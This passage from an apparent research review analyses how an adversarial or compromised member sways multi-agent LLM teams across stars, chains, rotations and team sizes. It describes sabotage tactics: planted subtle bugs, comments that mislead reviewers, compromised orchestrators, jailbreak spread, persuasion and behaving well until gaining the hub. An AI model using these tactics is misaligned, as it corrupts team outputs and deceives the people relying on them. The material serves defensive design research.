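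| Attacker's place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.65 |
| Complete graph | 0.33 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.24 |

The order, which the pull formulas predict, was the same across the model families, although some models were much easier to mislead than others.

Abedini and colleagues conclude that stars, which are common in systems led by an orchestrator, have a smaller safety margin than complete graphs. That is true if the attacker holds the hub, or can choose its place. If the attacker is equally likely to be any of the six members, the expected success rate in the star is

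$$\tfrac16\cdot 0.65+\tfrac56\cdot 0.24\approx 0.31,$$

which is slightly below the 0.33 of the complete graph. More generally, if $q$ is the probability that the bad member is at the hub, the star does better when

$$0.65\,q+0.24\,(1-q)<0.33,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q<0.22.$$

This break-even point is based on the honest members' answers, not the team's verdict. If the team takes the hub's answer as its verdict, a hostile hub makes the verdict wrong even when it persuades nobody, so the hub would have to be even safer for the star to be worth choosing.

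### A sound centre filters, a compromised one broadcasts

The central agent reads several workers' answers to the same question and passes on one. If it is sound, it can compare a bad worker's answer with the others before choosing. If it is compromised, no agent above it makes that comparison, and every member receives its version.

*Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026) tests this most clearly, because it compares compromised members in different positions within one hierarchy. Several Analyzers work with a Synthesizer on HarmBench, a set of requests that a safe model should refuse. The team produced harmful output for 19.5% of the requests with no compromised member, 27.0% with one compromised Analyzer, and 52.8% with a compromised Synthesizer. A single compromised model working alone reached 73.0%, so the honest Analyzers appear to have somewhat reduced the compromised Synthesizer's effect.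 Because of the models' safety training, these effects may differ in size for false answers.

In additional programming tests, Huang and colleagues also moved the fault to a higher-level agent. Camel scored 29.3 with a faulty Assistant, which does the work, and 25.3 with a faulty User, which gives the instructions. MetaGPT scored 26.8 with a faulty coder and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. These differences are seven or eight problems out of 164.

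Huang and colleagues also tested AgentVerse with a second faulty member alongside the faulty Solver. When they made members faulty by rewriting their instructions, the arithmetic score was 16 with the Solver alone, 14 with the Critic added and 2 with the Planner added. When they corrupted the members' messages instead, the scores were 20, 14 and 12. Each question is worth two points, so 14 and 12 differ by only one question, and only the fall to 2 clearly shows that adding a faulty Planner does more harm than adding a faulty Critic. They explain that an error in the plan misdirects all the later work, even if the other members do their jobs properly.

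The two papers' results agree where their designs overlap. In a smaller test, Huang and colleagues compared a four-member star, in which a leader coordinates three workers, with a complete graph of four. On arithmetic, the star's score fell from 36% to 30% with rewritten instructions and to 28% with corrupted messages, while the complete graph's fell from 28% to 20% and 16%. Huang and colleagues credit the leader with containing the errors, so the faulty member was presumably a worker. Abedini and colleagues also found a star with a bad leaf somewhat safer than a complete graph. The difference between the two structures' losses is small in both papers, and in Huang and colleagues' test it is only one or two questions out of 50.

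Some of the contradiction remains unexplained. Huang and colleagues never made the judge in MAD faulty, so their results can't show how much MAD's resilience depends on a sound judge. The two studies also used different attacks. Huang and colleagues' faulty members slipped errors into their work, while Abedini and colleagues' attacker argued for one answer for ten rounds. A judge that is good at spotting a coding error may be worse at resisting a persistent argument.

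A hierarchy also depends on messages arriving intact. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) tested faults in communication rather than in members. Of the tasks that succeeded without faults, flat teams failed between 36.8% and 61.6% when faults were introduced, depending on the model, while sequential and hierarchical teams failed about 97%. Switching to a flat structure recovered 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while switching to another model recovered at most 4.5%. Huang and colleagues also corrupted messages, but only those of one worker. If faults can also affect messages to and from the centre, the other members may have no other way to get the missing information, and the centre becomes a weakness even when it is honest.

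### Errors moving down a chain

In a one-way chain, an error reaches the end unless a later member corrects it. If $k$ members come after the bad one and each corrects the error with probability $c$, independently of the others, the error survives with probability

$$(1-c)^k.$$

With $c$ = 0.5, an error by the first of five members reaches the end 6% of the time, an error by the fourth does so half the time, and an error by the last always does. The last place is therefore the most dangerous in this chain, whereas the end of a two-way chain was the least influential place in *NetSafe*. The formula underestimates how often early errors survive, because copies of one model tend to miss the same mistakes. A later member may also build on the error, which makes it harder to remove.

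A member's influence depends on its role as well as its position. The chain in *Train Locally, Learn Together* has a Solver, a Verifier, a Corrector and a Decider. Compromising the Solver raised the rate of harmful output from 17.6% to 42.8%, while compromising any of the other three changed it less. A member that drafts the whole answer may do more damage than one that only approves or rejects it, even though the draft comes earlier in the chain.

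In *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim that chains are inherently fragile. They rebuilt MetaGPT's chain with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester. Each member works once and sees everything earlier members wrote. In the basic version, the tester writes a report that changes nothing, so the engineer's code is the final answer. In the corrected version, if the tester reports a problem, a sixth member, the fixer, rewrites the code.

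The saboteur was always the engineer. The researchers prompted it to write subtle bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early, and comments that mislead the tester. All members of a chain ran on the same model, so the fixer was no more capable than the saboteur. The table gives the percentage of the 164 programming problems that each chain solved, using the researchers' simplified prompts.

| Model and size, in billions of parameters | Honest engineer, no fixer | Saboteur, no fixer | Saboteur, with fixer |
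|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 4 | 84.15 | 81.71 | 84.76 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 | 91.46 | 70.73 | 92.07 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 | 97.56 | 43.90 | 96.95 |
| Gemma 3, 4 | 62.80 | 54.88 | 59.15 |
| Gemma 3, 12 | 84.15 | 56.71 | 78.66 |
| Gemma 3, 27 | 84.15 | 60.37 | 81.10 |

Larger models were generally better saboteurs. In the largest Qwen chain, the saboteur lowered the score by 53.7 points without correction but only 0.6 with it. With MetaGPT's original prompts, the same chain lost 39.0 points without a fixer and nothing with one. In Huang and colleagues' linear teams, rewritten instructions also did more damage with a more capable model, lowering scores by 17.4 points on GPT-3.5 and 37.1 on GPT-4o.

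Across the four chains whose models had at least 9 billion parameters, the saboteur broke 212 solutions without a fixer and 19 with one. The tester approved the faulty code in seven of those 19 cases. In one of the seven, it described a successful test on an input where the code fails, because it was reasoning about the code instead of running it. In eleven other cases, the tester reported a problem but the fixer's code still failed.

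The remaining case was a software error. The tester found the bug and recommended checking the repaired code until its status was "NO_ISSUES". The software searched the tester's report for that phrase, found it and skipped the fixer.

McAllister and colleagues conclude that chains are fragile because they lack a correction stage, not because of their shape. Their evidence is strong for short programming problems with a bad engineer. They did not test a bad architect, whose design the fixer would rely on, or an attacker that adapts to the tester's report. They also did not test a bad fixer, even though adding a fixer moves the most dangerous position from the engineer to the fixer, whose work no later agent corrects.

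### Two ways to add correction

Huang and colleagues tried two similar repairs. The Challenger is an addition to every member's instructions that lets it question the work it receives. The Inspector is an extra member that intercepts all messages, looks for errors and corrects them. These are the programming scores for Self-collaboration, the three-member chain:

| Fault in the coder | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
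|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Corrupted messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

With both defences, the chain recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 points it had lost to rewritten instructions (96.4%, the paper's best reported result). It recovered 93% of the loss from corrupted messages.

Averaged over the two kinds of fault, the Challenger and the Inspector did about equally well, scoring 71.4 and 71.1. The Inspector reads and can rewrite every message in the team, which makes it a new hub, and Huang and colleagues did not test what happens when it is compromised. The Challenger gives no member a special position, but it lowered the score by 1.6 points, or two or three problems out of 164, when there were no faults.

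A reviewer that only reads text can also be misled by comments in the code. In one example, the reviewer found a bug, but accepted the same code once a comment claimed that the bug had been corrected. Huang and colleagues report that such comments could mislead all six systems. Comments don't affect a compiler's checks. Self-collaboration uses a compiler, and its score fell only from 76.2 to 75.6 when the researchers planted syntax errors. Errors that compile but give wrong results cut the score to 40.9.

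### Speaking order as a hidden hierarchy

In a complete graph, every member has the same channels but may not get the same attention. Each member reads its peers' answers in an order set by the software that builds the prompt. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* that later answers have more influence.

In one study, ten members answered alone and then revised once. They wrote simultaneously, so a member's position was only its place in the list that the others read. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could put the members with right answers at the end of the list, an arrangement they call "Truth Last". On logic puzzles, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 41.2% to 64.0%, that of Qwen2.5-7B from 70.4% to 81.8% and that of GPT-4o mini from 87.2% to 90.4%. Qwen-plus scored 94.0% either way. The paper states in one sentence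 that the opposite order worked best, but this seems to be a mistake, since its conclusions all favour putting the truth last.

Wrong answers also gain influence when they come late. For each of three questions, Zhang and colleagues collected 40 right and 40 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B. They listed all the right answers first and then added wrong ones, and they also did the reverse. The outcome tended to follow whichever answers came last. They report that 20 late answers were enough to produce a 50% change against 40 earlier ones. A lone adversary fills only one place, so this result doesn't measure how much it would gain from being last.

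The pull formulas represent a favoured place as a higher attention weight. If coming last raised an adversary's weight from a fifth to a third in a complete graph of six agents, its pull would rise from 0.17 to 0.25 at $\psi$ = 0.5, with no change to the communication graph.

In a real team, the true answer isn't known, so Zhang and colleagues suggest putting the answer that agrees most with the others last. This gained 8.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B on the logic puzzles, 1.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.0 for GPT-4o mini. It would usually keep a lone adversary out of the last position. But if several honest members have made the same mistake that the adversary is defending, the rule puts that mistake in the strongest position.

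*When Order Matters* (2026) seems to show the reverse. In its debates, members speak one after another, and a strong model had more influence, and the team was more accurate, when it spoke before two weak models rather than after them. The results probably differ because the first speaker in a sequence reaches the others before they have answered, while in Zhang and colleagues' debates everyone has already answered and only the place in the list varies. Neither paper tested an adversary, but one would probably have the most influence by speaking first in a sequential debate or by being listed last in a simultaneous one.

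### Filling and checking the central place

The most influential member may be the one that assigns the tasks, combines the answers, rewrites messages in transit or writes last in a chain, even if it isn't in the middle of the diagram. A designer should check which members have these powers and avoid giving several of them to one member. In *MADBench* (2026), a compromised orchestrator could easily override the debaters because it dispatched the tasks, combined the answers and ran the tools that write files.

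The central place should go to a member with little exposure to outsiders. A member that reads web pages or incoming mail may pick up hostile instructions there, so it is safer at a leaf. In Abedini and colleagues' figures, the star stops being better than a complete graph once the hub has a 22% chance of being the bad member. The margin is small, because that chance is already 17% when all six members are equally likely to be the bad one. If every member that could serve as the hub is more exposed than the rest, a complete graph is safer. Rotating the central place is another option, because it limits how long a bad member can hold it.

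The hub should also be accurate, since an honest hub's view can account for half of the team's final opinion even when it is mistaken. Designers can test each candidate alone on questions with known answers and choose the best. This test finds weak members, but an adversary can pass it by answering correctly until it becomes the hub.

The centre can be checked during operation if the leaves answer before they read anything from it and the software stores those answers. If five honest leaves are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94% of the time, so a centre that often contradicts the majority should be investigated. The centre may still be right in any one case, because a good centre sometimes corrects a mistaken majority, and the leaves' errors may not be independent. The comparison has to run outside the centre's control, or a compromised centre could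 suppress it.

In a chain, the most exposed member should come early, with a corrector after it. Where possible, the corrector should run the work rather than just read it, for instance by running tests on the code. If it can only read, stripping out the author's comments first removes one way to mislead it. The software should take the corrector's verdict from a fixed field and treat anything unclear as a reported problem.

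## Rotating and randomising roles and neighbours

A designer who can't tell which member to trust as the hub can keep changing the members' places. The software can assign places at random once per task, which lowers the chance that the adversary holds the hub in any one task. It can move the hub to another member after each round, which shortens the adversary's time there. It can also give every member new neighbours in each round, which stops the adversary from working on the same two members throughout but brings more members into contact with it.

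### Drawing places once per task

In a star of six members with $\psi$ = 0.5 and equal attention, one adversary has a pull of 0.50 at the hub and 0.075 at a leaf. If the software draws the places at random and keeps them for the whole task, the average pull is

$$\tfrac16\cdot 0.50+\tfrac56\cdot 0.075\approx 0.15.$$

This is less than a third of the pull from the hub and slightly below the 0.17 of a complete graph.

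Over ten tasks with a new draw for each, however, the adversary holds the hub at least once with probability

$$1-\left(\tfrac56\right)^{10}\approx 0.84.$$

If the software instead drew the places once and kept them for all ten tasks, the average pull would be the same, but the adversary would hold the hub in all ten tasks with probability 17% and in none with probability 83%. Redrawing for each task therefore replaces a small chance of ten compromised tasks with a large chance of one or two. This is better for a team that labels thousands of documents, where a few errors do little harm, but worse for a team that approves payments, if a single wrong approval is enough for the attacker. Redrawing helps both teams if the attacker would otherwise choose the hub.

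The software can also choose at random which members take part. If one member of a pool of 20 is an adversary, a random panel of five includes it 25% of the time, and at least one of ten such panels includes it 94% of the time. In a fully connected panel, the adversary has a pull of 0.20 on the other four members, so its average pull over all panels is 0.05. In a complete graph of all 20 members, its pull is 0.05 in every task. At this value of $\psi$, using panels doesn't reduce the average pull, but a panel needs 10 channels instead of 190, and three quarters of panel decisions don't involve the adversary. The software could also draw three panels with no members in common and take the majority of their verdicts, since one adversary can sit on only one of them.

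A random draw ignores differences in ability. Li and colleagues had a star of one GPT-3.5 agent and five weaker Mistral 7B agents judge which replies were less harmful. Accuracy was 67.0% with the stronger model at the hub and 65.8% with it at a leaf. A random draw would put it at the hub a sixth of the time, for an average of 66.0%, about one percentage point lower than always placing it there. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) also reports that a team's performance varies substantially with which model holds which role.

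Rotation may do more harm when it moves a steady, honest member out of the hub. In *Persuasion from Within* (2026), an adversary tried to stop the other members from reaching a consensus within 20 rounds. When the adversary was the hub of a star, the team reached a consensus in only 1.8% of runs. When it was at a leaf and the hub was a stubborn honest member, the consensus rate was 7.7 percentage points higher than in runs without an attack. The adversary had learned its attack in a complete graph of four, so one trained for the leaf might do better. A consensus can also be wrong. Still, random placement would often move a steady, honest hub to a leaf, so it makes most sense when the designer has no reason to trust one member more than another.

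### Rotating the hub between rounds

The pull formulas assume a fixed graph, so a rotating hub requires calculating opinions round by round. Suppose each honest member gives 0.2 of its weight to its starting view, 0.6 to its current opinion and 0.2 to its peers, which corresponds to $\psi$ = 0.5. The adversary's opinion stays at 1, and the honest members' opinions start at 0. When the adversary is the hub, an honest member at $x$ moves to $0.6x+0.2$. When an honest member is the hub, the other honest members hear only the hub, and the adversary is one of the five members the hub hears.

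The table gives the honest members' average opinion after six rounds. In the rotating star, each member is the hub exactly once.

| Arrangement | When the adversary is the hub | Average honest opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed star | All six rounds | 0.48 |
| Fixed star | Never | 0.05 |
| Rotating star | Round 1 | 0.08 |
| Rotating star | Round 2 | 0.10 |
| Rotating star | Round 3 | 0.12 |
| Rotating star | Round 4 | 0.14 |
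| Rotating star | Round 5 | 0.17 |
| Rotating star | Round 6 | 0.21 |

When the adversary is placed at random, its pull averages 0.12 in the fixed star and 0.14 in the rotating star. Rotation therefore doesn't lower the average pull, but it removes the fixed star's worst case of 0.48. Over a full rotation of six rounds, each honest member gives the adversary all of its peer attention when the adversary is the hub, a fifth when the member itself is the hub, and none in the other four rounds. That averages one fifth, the same share as in a complete graph of six.

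An adversary does the most damage when its turn comes last, because the honest members have no rounds left to drift back towards their starting views. If the order is fixed, the adversary can work out when its turn will come and behave well until then.

Whether rotation improves the verdict depends on how sure the honest members are at the start. Suppose the team takes a majority vote after round 6, and the honest members begin with a 30% belief in the false answer. The fixed star gives the wrong verdict whenever the adversary is the hub, which is one placement in six. In the rotating star, every honest member keeps the right answer no matter which turn as hub the adversary gets. If the honest members begin at 45%, the fixed star still fails in one placement in six, but the rotating star fails for five of the adversary's six possible turns. Rotation gives the adversary moderate influence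 in every task, enough to change the verdict on hard questions but not on easy ones.

In a team of six, a full rotation also raises the adversary's chance of serving as the hub from 17% to 100%. In a three-round debate, only three members serve as the hub, so the chance is 50%. One turn may be all the adversary needs if the hub can run tools or send results to a customer. The hub in a rotating team should therefore only pass on messages, while the software counts the votes and controls the tools.

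### How new neighbours undo containment

Suppose each of eight members reads two randomly chosen peers in every round. The graph in any one round has as many incoming channels as a ring, but an honest member has a new 2/7 chance of hearing the adversary each time. After $r$ exchanges, the probability that it has heard the adversary at least once is

$$1-\left(\tfrac57\right)^r.$$

| Exchanges | Honest members that have heard the adversary directly, fixed ring | With new neighbours each round, on average |
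|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 13 | 2 | 6.9 |

After 13 exchanges, nearly all seven honest members have read the adversary's own messages. Its claim also spreads faster through other members. If everyone who receives the claim repeats it, it reaches four honest members in two rounds in a ring, and an average of 5.2 with new neighbours. The difference grows with team size. In a ring, the claim reaches at most two more members per round. With random neighbours, each member that repeats it has two readers on average, so the number repeating it can roughly triple each round until few members are left to reach.

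Niu and colleagues mention an older demonstration of such spread, *Agent Smith* (2024), in which software paired agents at random and a jailbreak (an input that makes a model ignore its safety training) passed from one agent to the next. If every carrier infects its partner, the number of carriers can double each round, from one to 1,024 in ten rounds. A false answer is usually less contagious than a jailbreak, but random pairing exposes new agents to both in the same way.

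Random neighbours also change the pull. If each honest member draws $k$ of its $N-1$ peers in every round and divides its attention equally among them, the average attention that it gives to any one peer is

$$\frac{k}{N-1}\cdot\frac1k=\frac{1}{N-1}.$$

This is the attention each peer gets in a complete graph. Each draw is independent of members' existing opinions, so the average opinion in every round follows the complete graph's equation exactly, however small $k$ is. For six members with $\psi$ = 0.5, the average pull settles at 0.17, compared with 0.15 in a fixed ring.

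The average increases only slightly, but the members far from the adversary lose their protection. The member opposite the adversary settles at 0.04 in the ring, but with new neighbours it averages 0.17, like everyone else. The adversary's two neighbours, which settle at 0.27 in the ring, benefit because they no longer stay next to it.

A designer who wants both random neighbours and containment can draw a random ring at the start of each task and keep it until the task ends. The software has to clear the members' memories between tasks, because otherwise contacts accumulate over tasks just as they do over rounds. In a ring of eight, a given honest member has a 97% chance of sitting next to the adversary at least once in ten tasks.

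### Rotating leaders in fault-tolerant computing

Computer scientists have long used rotation to keep a group of machines working when some of them are "Byzantine", meaning they may behave in any way, including lying. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes one such protocol, HotStuff. One machine leads each round and proposes a result, and the others vote. If two thirds accept the proposal, it becomes final. Otherwise, another machine leads the next round.

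Rotation by itself guarantees only that a bad leader can't block the group forever. The vote keeps a false proposal from becoming final. If one of six members is bad and the software draws the first leader at random, the group wastes its first round in a sixth of its tasks. Several bad leaders in a row waste several rounds, which is expensive when each round needs new calls to a language model. Jo simulated this worst case and found that the delay grew almost in a straight line with the number of bad leaders. In Jo's leaderless alternative, separate evaluators score all the answers at once, and the delay stayed at about 221 seconds. The simulation did not test persuasion.

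*A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies leader-based voting to language models, giving more voting weight to models with better answers and a better record of trust. Jo explains that the followers compare the leader's answer with their own and vote for it only if they judge it to be better. Even honest followers can therefore approve a mediocre answer. In Jo's example of seven agents, the agent with the fourth-best answer leads, and the three agents with worse answers vote for it. Their votes and the leader's own make a majority of four, so the three better answers are lost.

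On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, Jo's leaderless system scored 71%, compared with 64% for a two-thirds vote and 50% for a simple majority. The comparison assumes that the leader in the voting systems always has the lowest-ranked answer that could still win the vote, so it overstates the leaderless system's advantage over an ordinary rotation. Jo did not run either voting system with randomly chosen leaders.

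### Random committees and the conditions they need

Other systems randomly select a small committee to make the decision. *Consensus as Collapse Policy* (2026) describes how the Algorand blockchain selects a new committee this way for each step of a decision and requires each voter to prove that it was selected. *A Fair and Lightweight Consensus Algorithm for IoT* (2025) explains the verifiable random function, the tool behind such proofs. Each member runs the function on a public number, called the seed, and its own secret key. The function returns a random number and a proof that the member calculated it correctly.

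A random committee usually has about the same share of bad members as the whole pool, but a small one can have a much larger share by chance. If four of 20 members are bad, a committee of five has a bad majority 3.2% of the time. A committee of nine can't have one, because that would take five bad members and there are only four. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking that a provider ran the language model it charged for, therefore allows a larger committee to review a disputed verdict.

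These guarantees depend on three conditions:

- **Fixed identities.** If an adversary in a team of six can register four copies of itself, it holds five of the ten places and becomes the hub half the time. *Accord* (2026), a system for settling disputes on a blockchain, draws jurors in proportion to the money they have deposited, so splitting a deposit among several accounts gains nothing.
- **An unpredictable draw that nobody can repeat.** *A Fair and Lightweight Consensus Algorithm for IoT* requires members to fix their keys before the seed exists and allows no attacker to control the seed. *Accord* freezes the random number, so nobody can keep drawing until a favourable panel appears.
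- **Checkable outputs.** Honest members must be able to recognise a false proposal. A verifier in *VeriLLM* can repeat part of the computation and compare the results.

An agent team can easily meet the first two conditions if ordinary software, which no member can influence, keeps the list of members and makes the draw, because an agent that assigned the places could appoint itself. The third is much harder. A team can test code by running it, but has no such test for most statements about history. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that classical fault tolerance assumes predictable, verifiable behaviour and a fixed number of bad members. Language models answer partly at random, and the number of compromised agents can grow during operation. An adversary may also persuade honest agents of a false answer before they vote, whereas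 a bad leader can't persuade a correctly programmed machine to accept an invalid signature.

### Experiments with changing graphs

The available experiments on language-model teams show whether changing neighbours harms reasoning, but none included an adversary. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues gave each of eight agents two newly drawn peers in every round. Li and colleagues briefly tried something similar in an appendix to their 2024 paper, where each agent saw each peer's previous answer with a fixed probability. *PEAR* (Feng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used random neighbours as a baseline for its method, with five agents and five rounds.

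The table compares average accuracy in percent. The averages for Feng and colleagues combine the paper's results for six models on four tests.

| Experiment | Fixed ring | Random neighbours | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o mini, five tests | 76.3 | 76.9 | not run |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 84.5 | 84.0 | 84.5 |
| Feng and colleagues, six models, four tests | 67.9 | 69.0 | 69.0 |

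Random neighbours scored within about one point of the fixed ring in all three experiments. Wang and colleagues found no reliable advantage for either, and with the newer GPT-5.6 Luna the two differed by less than a point on each of three tests. In Gou and Liu's experiment, random neighbours also did no better than a ring. A designer who changes neighbours at random should therefore expect little change in accuracy.

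Wang and colleagues saved tokens by stopping at round 3, but they didn't stop the ring then, so the saving may come entirely from the shorter debate and isn't evidence for changing neighbours. Unlike the other two versions, Li and colleagues' can leave a member of a small team with no peer answers to check its own against. With five peers and a 0.4 probability of seeing each one's answer, a member sees two answers on average but none about 8% of the time.

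Feng and colleagues' figures hint that changing neighbours does not help members resist false claims, though the false claims in their study were honest mistakes. Members with random neighbours changed a right answer to a wrong one in 11.5% of the cases where they could have, compared with 11.1% in the fixed ring.

The paper's own method, PEAR, averaged 74.8%. It keeps a sparse pattern of channels and reassigns members' places in it before each round. Its scoring rule favours channels that lead from a confident member to an unsure one with a different answer, and penalises giving many listeners to a member who has low confidence or whose criticism others have often accepted. PEAR's lead of 5.7 points over random neighbours suggests that the benefit comes from choosing neighbours well rather than from changing them. The paper's text gives lower averages than its results table, such as 0.701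 for PEAR.

The penalty for past influence can defend against a successful persuader only if some places in the pattern have more listeners than others, so that the persuader can be moved to a place with fewer. In a ring every member has two listeners, so the penalty is the same however places are assigned. An adversary could exploit the rest of the scoring rule by always reporting the highest confidence and defending an answer that nobody else holds, because the rule sends such members to the least certain listeners. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on members to report their own confidence.

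No published experiment appears to have rotated the hub or redrawn neighbours between rounds while one member deliberately misled the others. The nearest evidence comes from Abedini and colleagues, who placed the attacker at random among the five leaves or among all members of the complete graph, then kept it there for all ten rounds. Their results therefore apply to drawing places once per task. Until someone tests a rotating hub or changing neighbours with an adversary in the team, designers can rely only on the calculations.

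## Whether adding honest members dilutes one adversary

A designer can also leave the adversary where it is and add honest members around it. The adversary has one vote however large the team is, but during the discussion it can persuade honest members to vote for the false answer.

A single adversary overturned a majority of five honest agents in one of Abedini and colleagues' runs with Gemini 3 Flash. The six agents, connected in a star, had to pick a tool for sending a text message and checking the balance of a messaging account. All five honest agents chose the right tool, SMS_v2, in their opening answers, so a vote at that point would have gone five to one in its favor. The adversary, at a leaf, argued that the obvious name was a trap and that the real messaging tool was petFood. The honest hub adopted this answer in round 1, and the four honest leaves followed in round 2, which made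 the vote unanimous for petFood.

### One wrong vote among many

Suppose the members vote without any discussion. Each honest member is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the adversary always votes for the wrong answer, and the verdict is right only if more than half of all votes are right. In a team of three, both honest members have to be right, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. In a team of five, at least three of the four honest members have to be right:

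$$4\,(0.8)^3(0.2)+(0.8)^4\approx 0.82.$$

| Members | Accuracy with one adversary | Accuracy with all honest | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64% | 90% | 26 |
| 5 | 82% | 94% | 12 |
| 7 | 90% | 97% | 7 |
| 9 | 94% | 98% | 4 |

At this level of accuracy, a team with an adversary does about as well as an all-honest team with four fewer members. A team of three with an adversary therefore needs four more honest members to reach the 90% that an all-honest team of three gets.

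Adding honest members dilutes an adversary much more slowly on hard questions. If honest members are right 60% of the time, a team of nine with one adversary is right 59% of the time, slightly less often than an honest member working alone. If honest members are usually wrong, adding more of them will not make the vote reliable.

The calculation treats all wrong votes as votes for the same answer. On a question with many possible answers, honest members may make different mistakes, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes. The adversary then does less damage, unless it can see the other answers first and vote for the most common wrong one.

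### Copies that make the same mistakes

Copies of one model tend to miss the same questions, so an extra copy adds a vote but little new evidence. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two members' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The variance of the share of right votes among $n$ members is then $1+(n-1)\rho$ times what it would be if they were independent. The team's votes vary as much as those of

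$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent members. This is the team's effective size, and it can never exceed $1/\rho$.

For example, suppose all the copies share a false belief that makes them wrong on 10% of questions. On the other 90%, each copy is right eight times out of nine, independently of the others, so its overall accuracy is still 80%. Two copies are both right on 0.9 × (8/9)² = 71.1% of questions, compared with 64% if they were independent. Dividing the difference by the variance of a single vote, 0.8 × 0.2, gives $\rho$ = 0.44. Nine such copies have an effective size of 2.0, and adding more copies cannot raise it above 2.25.

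| Members | Effective size without an adversary | Accuracy with one adversary | Accuracy with all honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 71% | 87% |
| 5 | 1.8 | 84% | 89% |
| 9 | 2.0 | 89% | 90% |

The adversary has little effect on the team of nine, but the team still gets every question in the shared 10% wrong, and adding more copies will not change that. Effective size measures how much the votes vary, not how often the majority is right. Nine of these copies do much better than two independent members would, because their errors are independent on most questions.

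Copies of a model can also be unsure about the same questions, which helps the adversary more than a shared false belief does. When each honest member has an even chance of being right, the honest votes split almost equally, and one more vote often decides the result. On such questions, a single adversary in a team of 21 lowers accuracy from 50% to 41%. A designer can measure how much the members' errors overlap by having them answer test questions alone and checking how often two of them get the same one wrong.

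### The pull on a growing team

Discussion adds a second kind of influence, which the pull measures. In a complete graph with equal attention, each of the $H$ honest members gives the adversary a share $1/H$ of its peer attention. Putting this into the pull formula gives

$$p=\frac{K}{K+H},\qquad K=\frac{\psi}{1-\psi}.$$

The honest members' average final opinion is therefore a weighted average in which each honest member's starting opinion has weight 1 and the adversary's has weight $K$. At $\psi$ = 0.5, $K$ is 1, so the adversary counts as much as any honest member and its share of the total weight is $1/N$ in a team of $N$. At $\psi$ = 0.9, it counts as much as nine honest members.

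The table compares this pull with the pull from a leaf and from the hub of a star.

| Members | Complete graph, ψ = 0.5 | Complete graph, ψ = 0.9 | Leaf, ψ = 0.5 | Leaf, ψ = 0.9 | Hub, ψ = 0.5 | Hub, ψ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

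Doubling a complete graph from four members to eight halves the pull at $\psi$ = 0.5 but reduces it by only a quarter at $\psi$ = 0.9.

In a star, a hostile hub misleads the honest members just as much when the team grows, because each new leaf hears only the hub. Abedini and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a larger team is safer in every graph they studied, including this one, because they measure the adversary's share. That share includes the adversary's own opinion, which makes up less of it in a larger team. At $\psi$ = 0.5, this lowers a hostile hub's share from 0.63 in a team of four to 0.56 in a team of eight.

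Adding honest members to a ring doesn't help the adversary's neighbours either. The average pull falls because the new members are further from the adversary, but at $\psi$ = 0.5 the two neighbours settle at 0.27 in any ring of six or more.

Even in a complete graph, adding honest members dilutes the adversary's influence only if its share of attention shrinks as they join. The original pull formula contains $\psi$ and $w$ but not the number of members, so an adversary that keeps a fifth of everyone's attention has a pull of 0.17 for $\psi$ = 0.5 and 0.64 for $\psi$ = 0.9, whether the team has six members or 600. By Abedini and colleagues' limit for very large teams, an adversary that holds more than a ninth of everyone's attention at $\psi$ = 0.9 accounts for more than half of the team's opinion, however many honest members join.

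An adversary might keep a fixed share of the team's attention if everyone spends the discussion answering it. More moderately, it might get three times as much attention as each honest peer. At $\psi$ = 0.5, its pull would then be 0.38 in a team of four and 0.13 in a team of twenty, so adding honest members still dilutes its influence, but it takes more of them. A software-enforced limit on message length would remove one way of getting extra attention.

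Adding honest members may not change the team's answer until their belief in the false answer falls below 50%, when they can all switch at once. Suppose $\psi$ is 0.9 and every honest member starts with a 20% belief in the false answer. Each settles at a belief of $0.2+0.8p$. In a complete graph of eight, that is 65%, and all seven honest members adopt the false answer, while in a complete graph of twenty it is 46%, and none of them does. The team needs at least 16 honest members to keep the right answer, so growing from four members to twelve would triple the number of agents and still produce the wrong answer.

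### Experiments with two to eight members

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test on older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. Teams of two to six members, including one adversary, answered questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. They debated for three rounds, then took a majority vote.

With two members, the team's accuracy was close to zero, since one honest member can't outvote the adversary. Larger teams were more accurate, but their accuracy fell over the rounds by a similar proportion at every size. Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that the adversary persuades the others regardless of how many there are.

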